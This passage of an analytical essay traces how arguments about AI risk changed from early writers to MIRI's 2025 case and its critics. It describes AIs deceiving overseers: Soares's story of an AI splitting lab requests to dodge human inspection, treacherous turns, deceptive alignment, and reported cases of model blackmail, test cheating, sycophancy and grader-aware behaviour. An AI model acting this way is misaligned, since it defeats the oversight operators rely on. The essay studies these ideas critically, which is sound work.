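In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. That year MIRI also published *The Problem*, a shorter introduction to the same danger, written independently of the book. *The Problem* argues that developers grow AIs instead of designing them, and that training gives an AI unpredictable proxies for what the developers wanted. It compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food that was a reliable guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

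MIRI distinguishes between choosing a bad goal, as in stories about careless wishes, and failing to give the AI the goal that was chosen. It considers the second problem more fundamental and says developers are extremely far from being able to give an AI any goal they choose. Yudkowsky had part of this idea long before, since his dispute with Hibbard was about an AI learning its goal wrongly. But the emphasis on the second problem is a considerable change from the genies and golems in other early texts.

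MIRI also warns that an AI can be docile when that is convenient, much as Yudkowsky and colleagues did in 2010. It adds that developers who reject AIs with suspicious thoughts may drive those thoughts "underground." It says the first AIs to plot against their evaluators are bad at it, which leads some observers to dismiss the danger too early. This partly agrees with Goertzel, who had expected young AIs to lie badly. Yudkowsky had told Caplan to expect no early sign from a paperclip maximizer, but in 2025 MIRI accepts that weaker systems do give signs and worries that people will draw the wrong conclusion from them.

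Soares had described a stranger possibility in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). An AI sends lists of experiments to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it not to think about deceiving them. It notices that long lists cause delays. The delays happen because people stop to inspect the lists, but whenever the AI starts to think about those people, its training cuts the thought off. So it translates the difficulty into an abstract puzzle, like those it solves for strategy games and network routing. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first.

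Soares called the story's details unlikely, but he argued that deceiving the operators really would serve the AI's aims, and that a good general problem solver tends to find whatever serves its aims. Developers can train an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts with little loss of ability, he argued, but they can't stop it from looking at problems in new ways without crippling it. He concluded that an AI's apparent honesty early on is weak evidence about how it will behave later.

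Yudkowsky's flight recorder might not catch this AI, because the AI never makes a recognizable decision to hide anything. But Soares's argument depends on the AI being very good at combining ideas from different fields, and he doesn't estimate how good it would have to be.

### Early and later mechanisms side by side

Each group of rows starts with one or more early ideas and continues with the later accounts closest to them.

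| Account | Source of the wrong goal | Ability required | Must the AI intend to deceive? | Is the end sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion box (2011) | Designers | Unlimited computing power | No | Not stated |
| Reward hacking (2016) | A measure that designers write or a system learns | Little | No | Usually not |
| Party plan (2015) | The user's ratings | Better than the user at the task | No | Not stated |
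| Costly oversight (2016) | Cheap signals in place of careful judgment | Little | No | Not stated |
| Treacherous turn (2014) | Left open | Enough to fool overseers, then to defeat them | Yes, in the main version | Yes |
| Deceptive alignment (2019) | Training | Some idea of what training selects for | Yes | It can be |
| Influence-seeking systems (2019) | Training | A detailed understanding of the world | Yes | Yes, after small failures |
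| False utopia (2003) | Programmers | Superhuman | No | Not stated |
| Getting what you measure (2019) | Measures that people choose | Little at first | No | No |
| Smiling faces (2003–2008) | Examples that programmers choose | Superhuman | No | Yes |
| MIRI's case (2025) | Training | Superhuman for the catastrophe | Not always | Yes |

The ability column shows the most consistent change. Several later accounts describe failures that a system could produce long before it was superhuman. Overseers may therefore have more chances to study such failures while they can still correct them. Researchers can also check these accounts with experiments, as Højmark and colleagues did, whereas nobody could test the smiling faces on a real machine.

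Flattery is the hardest of the newer worries to match with an early text. The closest passage in Christiano's posts is in *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, where he wrote that an AI trained on ratings looks for the answers that score highest rather than good ones. Such answers might exploit the raters' misconceptions or biases, even if the AI only presents arguments as text. He didn't mention an AI that praises a user's bad idea. But liking praise is a bias, so flattery looks like a new case of a mechanism he had described.

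His main defense was to have other AIs point out the manipulation, because he had not come across an error that was harder to point out than to exploit. He saw that those AIs might manipulate people too, and suggested checking them with simpler, safer ones. This defense may work less well against flattery, because a user can be warned that an answer is flattering, believe the warning, and still rate the answer highly.

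## Revision or continuation: the dispute since 2019

Well before chatbots provided new evidence, people were arguing about whether the case for AI risk had changed. In February 2019 Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the early arguments with the ones his colleagues were using. He found a real change, but not the one critics usually describe.

### The jump in ability

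Adamczewski thought Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in what a single AI can do. The jump explains how one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage and why developers couldn't correct its goals by trial and error. It also makes a treacherous turn likely.

Christiano and Katja Grace kept the worry about flawed goals but dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They argued that AIs working throughout the economy would gradually push human values aside, but took no firm position on whether this would count as an existential catastrophe. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski observed that nobody had set out these newer arguments in as much detail as Bostrom had set out his.

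A reader who summarized his analysis explained that without the jump, weaker systems would probably try and fail to hide their goals before any system succeeded, much as Goertzel had expected. But the reader wasn't convinced that people would then fix the problem, since a flaw may be obvious but hard to remove, and people may keep running a flawed AI because it is useful.

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with another researcher at the institute. Garfinkel thought that if progress was gradual, people would probably see "low-level versions" of an AI deceiving its designers before they saw extreme ones. He compared this to climate change, which he said people are handling badly, but much better than if the climate had changed overnight.

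He also questioned arguments that start from what most possible AIs would want. An airplane with 100 windows has 2^100 combinations of open and closed windows, and only one of them has every window closed. That doesn't make airplanes likely to fly with open windows, because engineers aim for the safe combination. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that developers can tell which combination they have, and the early writers who warned about testing denied this.

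Garfinkel was unhappy with both generations of argument. He thought the detailed ones had serious gaps, and that many of the more plausible ones amounted to a couple of recent blog posts. He wouldn't have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars of funding based on those posts alone. This undervalues the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, which stated its conditions fairly exactly, but it is a reasonable complaint about much of the rest.

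### A change of emphasis

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who sorted the field's arguments in 2019, wrote that when people keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it, this is a warning sign that they are reasoning toward what they want to believe. A reader who had taken part in the early discussions thought this was unfair. The reader wrote that many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared early on, but "perhaps later didn't get written up clearly" or got less emphasis than the danger of an AI that maximizes one goal.

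Ngo apologized for any offense and suggested three explanations. Newcomers might have joined because of the old arguments, disagreed with them and developed their own. The original writers might have changed their minds. Or people might have misread those writers, or the writers might have overemphasized some of their beliefs, in which case only the emphasis had changed. He doubted that any one of these explained everything.

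Another commenter thought the change was mostly one of emphasis. If taking over the world requires five separate mental abilities rather than five hundred, developers might build all five themselves, so there is no need to assume that the AI first improves itself. A comment on Adamczewski's analysis suggested that what counted as the field had changed. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but they weren't considered part of the field then.

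Ngo and his critic also disagreed about how much such changes matter. The critic pointed out that people in important fields change their arguments too, so change is evidence against a field only if there is more of it than you would expect in an important one. Ngo seems to have accepted this logic, but he replied that he had found more change than he expected, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good."

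If the arguments changed only in emphasis, the old texts should already contain the later ones, however briefly. They do contain the warning that an AI may fake good behavior, which Yudkowsky made in 2001. The claim that AI could be dangerous without a sudden jump is much harder to find in them, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom both had a very rapid rise to superintelligence in mind. Adamczewski was right to treat the shift to that claim as a substantial change.

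### What GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and it usually did what people meant. That October, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make MIRI's writers somewhat more optimistic. He opened with a caveat: "I'm not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values." He agreed that MIRI had always thought it would be harder to make an AI care about those values than to make it understand them.

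Barnett's argument was about a different problem, which MIRI called *value identification*. Solving it means producing a function that takes any outcome and returns a rating of how good it is. An AI that merely understands people doesn't provide this, because it might lie or not answer. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and read its answer. He expected later models to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Developers would then have the function, but they would still have to make an AI pursue the outcomes the function rates highly.

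Barnett claimed that MIRI's writers had once considered both tasks hard and now talked as if only the second had ever worried them. He quoted a 2016 paper on value learning in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that the broom's goal left out other things Mickey cares about.

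Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He wrote that putting something into an AI's preferences is different from putting it into its predictions, and much harder, and that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need ball bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect it to work.

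Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned, and Barnett was largely right. But Yudkowsky also explained in his reply why he thinks the complexity of human values matters. If developers have only an unreliable way to put anything into an AI's preferences, a complicated goal gives them more to get wrong. For example, a method that gets each part of a goal right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get all the parts of a 20-part goal right only about 36% of the time.

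A commenter suggested on Barnett's behalf that the goal no longer has 20 parts, because a programmer can write a short instruction to ask GPT-4 what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary. Someone else objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and solves nothing. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be built into the AI and share its knowledge. This is a good answer about speed and context, but it doesn't explain why the AI would act on the advice.

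Another commenter argued that an AI's chance of ending up with the intended goal depends on how simple that goal is compared with others, not on how many bits it takes to specify. Suppose training favors simple goals, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chance of being the one an AI ends up with. If the intended goal takes 100 bits to specify and an unwanted one takes 90, the unwanted goal is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely. For an AI that knows more about the world, the two goals might take only 30 bits and 20 bits, but the odds against the intended one would still be about 1,000 to 1. On this view, GPT-4's understanding of people is good news only if it makes the right goal simpler *relative to* the wrong ones. The commenter didn't claim to know whether it does.

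Some readers doubted that prediction and preference are so clearly separate in a system like GPT-4, which does useful work by predicting text. One reasonably asked what evidence anyone had that such models only predict human preferences and don't hold them. Nobody in the discussion had a method for settling the question.

### What Soares and Bensinger remembered

Soares answered Barnett by quoting the abstract of his own value learning paper, which warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended." He took this to confirm that he was not reinterpreting his old view in hindsight.

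But this appears to be the same paper that Barnett had quoted. It contains both the claim that human preferences are hard to extract and the claim that an AI might understand them without acting on them. So Barnett is right about the history, at least for MIRI around 2016. Most of his quotations date from 2016 and 2017, though, so they are weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 2003 or Bostrom in 2014.

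Soares disagreed more about what GPT-4 had achieved. He said the difficult part was always "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for," rather than working out what to do when Alice is in labor and the car has a flat tire, and that people can't single out such concepts just by answering ethical questions. Several readers argued more simply that GPT-4's verdicts are a proxy for what people value, and that a powerful system searching for whatever scores highest may find something that GPT-4 wrongly rates as wonderful. This is the same problem as in the smiling-faces example, although GPT-4 is a much better recognizer than the one in that example.

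Barnett thought ordinary human judgment was a high enough standard, and noted that Yudkowsky had said he wasn't asking for AIs to share human values exactly. How well GPT-4's judgment would hold up against a much stronger system is an empirical question, and its sensible answers to ordinary dilemmas do little to settle it.

Bensinger called it "a weirdly common misunderstanding" that MIRI's case depended on AIs being bad at language. He pointed out that MIRI's first technical research agenda, from 2014, explicitly denied this. But he acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language this well before it matched people at science, and called this an update to some of their models of AI.

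One reader on MIRI's side of the argument wrote, about a year after the post, that "we" had changed "our" minds between about 2007 and 2023. The reader recalled that people in 2007 believed only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that it would kill everyone first. The reader also found it implausible that the wish essay was not about AI, as Yudkowsky's note claimed.

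The dispute over GPT-4 is mostly about where a bad goal would come from, so it bears only indirectly on whether anyone would notice one. Writers who no longer assume that an AI would take instructions literally should expect far fewer absurd failures in testing, but Sotala had already dropped that assumption in 2015.

### Is good behavior part of a plan?

In a later thread, Barnett and others discussed Bostrom's story of researchers reassured by steadily improving tests. A commenter supplied the rest of the passage, in which Bostrom defines the treacherous turn and describes how one could happen. The commenter wanted to show that good behavior like that of today's AIs was already part of Bostrom's story in 2014.

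Barnett answered that language models "are clearly not playing nice as part of a strategic decision." He thought they were general AIs that did what people want, rather than pretending to until they became stronger. He said he knew the old arguments well and had repeated them to others after reading Bostrom's book, but that the new evidence looked very different from what Bostrom had described.

The commenter has the better reading of Bostrom. In the same passage, Bostrom warns against assuming that every treacherous turn begins with a strategy. His example is an AI that sincerely tries to please its sponsor until it thinks of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Before that, the AI would also do what people want, so Barnett's observation fits this kind of turn as well as it fits his own view.

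Barnett may still be right about the models, but he needs evidence other than their good behavior, because a model that was only pretending would behave well too. A commenter on his 2023 post had offered some. The commenter argued that any scheming character hidden inside GPT-4 must be simple, because most of the model's capacity seems to go into producing coherent text. Goertzel had said something similar about young AIs with no computing power to spare. The argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

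### An unfalsifiable theory?

After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Barnett and two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize made a broader accusation. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they wrote that the pair hold "an unfalsifiable theory that only ever explains data after the fact." They asked for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and said the book had none. They did not ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

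They especially criticized the claim that an AI's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives. They wrote that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could have many motives, from generosity to a plot to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

The example works because almost no coworkers are poisoners. If one in a million is, and poisoners bring cookies as often as anyone else, the cookies are no evidence either way, and the chance of a plot stays at one in a million. People who worry about AI think the chance of a bad goal is high to begin with, because of how training works. The example is a good reminder that somebody has to argue for the starting probability, which was also Goertzel's complaint about Bostrom, but it doesn't show that the probability is low for AI.

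Barnett and colleagues attacked the argument for a high starting probability. The book compares training to evolution, as MIRI's shorter introduction does. But evolution can select only genes, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a network. Barnett and colleagues thought training was more like bringing up a child. Someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

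They also rejected the idea that people get only one try. There are many steps between a powerless AI and one that could conquer the world, and they placed Microsoft in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily wipe out humanity. Developers made language models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. This is good evidence that iteration works on flaws people can see, but weak evidence about hidden ones.

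One commenter replied that an argument can be sound before any experiments have been done, particularly if it implies that the evidence will arrive late. Another thought it hardly mattered whether an AI's motives were alien, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences might be disastrous too.

### MacAskill and Bensinger on the book

The philosopher Will MacAskill is less dismissive of the danger. He puts the risk from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, depending on what counts, and calls the current situation crazy. But he was disappointed with the book, writing that he had hoped for a worldview with "meaningful updates in light of the latest developments in ML and AI safety."

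Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes one of the clearest statements from MIRI's side of what had changed. It quotes a private comment in which Yudkowsky explained why the book says little about his old thesis that human values are fragile. That thesis concerned an AI that cares about, for example, love, happiness and freedom, but not music. Yudkowsky now thinks current methods are too crude to produce "that kind of close miss." He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training, but whose favorite outcomes outside training are nothing like what its makers hoped for.

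This is an update, but a pessimistic one, and MacAskill presumably meant a more hopeful one. It also moves Yudkowsky's main worry toward context-change failure, which he had described to Hibbard in 2003.

They also disagreed about gradual progress. MacAskill thought the book skipped the most important period, when AIs somewhat below or around human level could help people align the next generation, which could help with the one after that. Bensinger replied with the example of a ruler who thinks a coup is impossible because his general receives only one new soldier a day. The army still eventually becomes big enough for a coup, and testing the general before then reveals little about how he will behave afterward.

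The example shows that slow growth doesn't remove the danger, but it leaves out that each extra month of growth gives the ruler more chances to discover the plot. A rash general will try too early and lose, and a talkative one will sound out the wrong officer, so only a patient and discreet general lasts long enough to succeed. Bensinger did consider a ruler who can read the general's mind and see him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet. The ruler could train him to stop wondering, but couldn't be sure that the training would last once the army was big enough.

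According to Bensinger, the book's catastrophe doesn't require a sudden jump, and the book leaves a jump out of its fictional disaster partly to make this clear. If so, MIRI has dropped the assumption that Adamczewski found at the center of the early case. Bensinger still thinks a sudden jump is likely. He also recalled that Christiano, the best-known advocate of smooth progress, gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics might raise his estimate to 50%, and he then lost the bet.

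MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood him on several points. He favors slowing AI down at the critical stage and wants governments to have more ways to do it. But he found no reason, in the book or in Bensinger's reply, to be confident that all the work people do before that stage will be insufficient.

### Words and mechanisms

Both sides sometimes rely on a familiar phrase even though the ideas behind it differ. The clearest case is "the genie knows, but doesn't care," the title of Bensinger's 2013 essay. People now use it to mean that an AI may ignore the goals its developers try to give it. Barnett reread the essay and found that it describes nearly the opposite, an AI that cares about the goal its programmers wrote and pursues it exactly, but doesn't care what they meant.

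He is right. The essay is about programmers who choose a bad goal, whereas MIRI's 2025 account stresses programmers' failure to give an AI the goal they chose. Ngo had noticed in 2019 that the field was worrying about that failure much more than before. A later argument with similar wording therefore isn't necessarily a continuation of the earlier one.

However, a strict comparison of mechanisms doesn't always favor the critics. In both the 2010 warning about mimicked benevolence and the 2019 account of deceptive alignment, the AI behaves well to avoid a threat and stops once the threat is gone. The threat is destruction in the 2010 warning and retraining in the 2019 account, but the mechanism is the same. The defenders clearly have the stronger case here, even without the genie example.

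### Which systems did the early writers mean?

Yudkowsky's defense is that his claims were about superintelligence. He wrote that "intermediate trajectories are harder to predict than endpoints," and that he had not expected GPT-4. Another commenter, whose view of AI was close to MIRI's, thought people read too much into systems below human level. This commenter took GPT-4 as slight evidence that parts of alignment are easier and very strong evidence that capable AI is easier to build.

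This argument works for the claim that a superintelligence will understand people, since studying a weaker machine can neither refute nor confirm it. There is also evidence from the time that Yudkowsky expected very little gap between a machine that understands English and a superintelligence. In 2010, someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." If he had been right, nobody would have had years to observe AIs that understand English and don't control anything.

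But the same defense fails for hidden failure. An AI has a reason to fake good behavior only while people can still stop it, so the warning is about AIs that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied already adjusted its behavior to its beliefs about its grader, so at least part of the skill needed to fake good behavior already exists. Critics therefore have the stronger argument here, because defenders can't say both that the warning is about the AIs people are testing and that those AIs are too weak to count as evidence about it.

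They can say that an AI also needs a lasting goal that conflicts with what people want, and that a model may have the skill without the goal. This is reasonable, but by saying it they concede that a capable model might not be hiding anything.

### Credit for predicting good behavior

Bostrom predicted that AIs would behave better and better for a long time, and on the whole they have become more obedient. Defenders sometimes treat this as support for him. It favors his view over that of anyone who expected dangerous AIs to misbehave openly from the start, as Yudkowsky largely did in 2001, but not over that of Barnett, who thinks the models behave well because training works and so expects the same observations. As with a single passed test, evidence that both sides expected shouldn't change anyone's mind about which is right.

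Good behavior is therefore consistent with Bostrom's theory, but it doesn't favor the theory over its main rival. Barnett and colleagues go too far when they say that such theories never make clear predictions in advance, because Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that unsafe AIs might mimic benevolence. But this prediction can't distinguish their view from the optimists'.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite *bad* behavior as evidence. The online supplement to their book lists six examples, including a Claude model that blackmailed and schemed, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic. They say these look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are distinctly human vices, and so poor evidence of alien motives.

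Using such examples has a cost. Let *T* be the theory and *E* the observation of strange behavior. Then

P(*T*) = P(*E*) × P(*T* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*T* | not *E*)

If seeing *E* would raise the probability of *T*, then not seeing it must lower that probability. Suppose someone thinks the theory is 50% likely to be true, and that strange behavior is 80% likely if it is true and 40% likely if it is false. Seeing strange behavior would raise the theory's probability to 67%, and not seeing any would lower it to 25%.

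So if the six examples are evidence for the theory, years without any such examples would have been evidence against it. The theory is therefore more testable than its critics allow, and defenders who cite the examples can't also say that good behavior in the same situations would have been uninformative. They could reasonably say that both kinds of evidence are weak, or that both apply only to models too clumsy to hide.

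### What would have counted against it

Yudkowsky had told Caplan that years of ordinary life alongside an AI that could pass for human would count against his own view. But that tests how quickly catastrophe would follow, not whether a flawed AI would look safe beforehand.

Garfinkel's point about low-level deception is a better test of that. If AIs improve gradually and people keep catching their poor attempts at deceit, this supports the idea that AIs can come to have reasons to deceive, but counts against a turn that comes without warning. People caught the blackmail and scheming in the book's own list, so those cases fit a mixture of Bostrom's view and Goertzel's better than a turn that gives no sign. MIRI's 2025 view that early plotters will be clumsy is a sensible amendment to the theory.

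In 2023, Barnett pressed Soares for a more specific prediction, asking him to name a kind of moral judgment that people can make but that AI models won't be able to make by, say, 2028. Soares first declined because he thought the request rested on a misunderstanding. He then said he didn't expect the next models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to work out for themselves that people should point a superintelligence at human values indirectly rather than try to list them. He added that this only loosely tested the ability he cared about, and that passing the test wouldn't make a model safe to rely on.

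Critics are right that this is thin. Danaher asked in 2015 what evidence would be enough to trust an AI, and nobody at MIRI has given an answer that a developer could use. But optimists don't do much better. Bensinger asked people who hope that AIs will help solve alignment what result would convince them that the approach isn't working, and how early they would expect to see it. MacAskill replied but didn't name a result.
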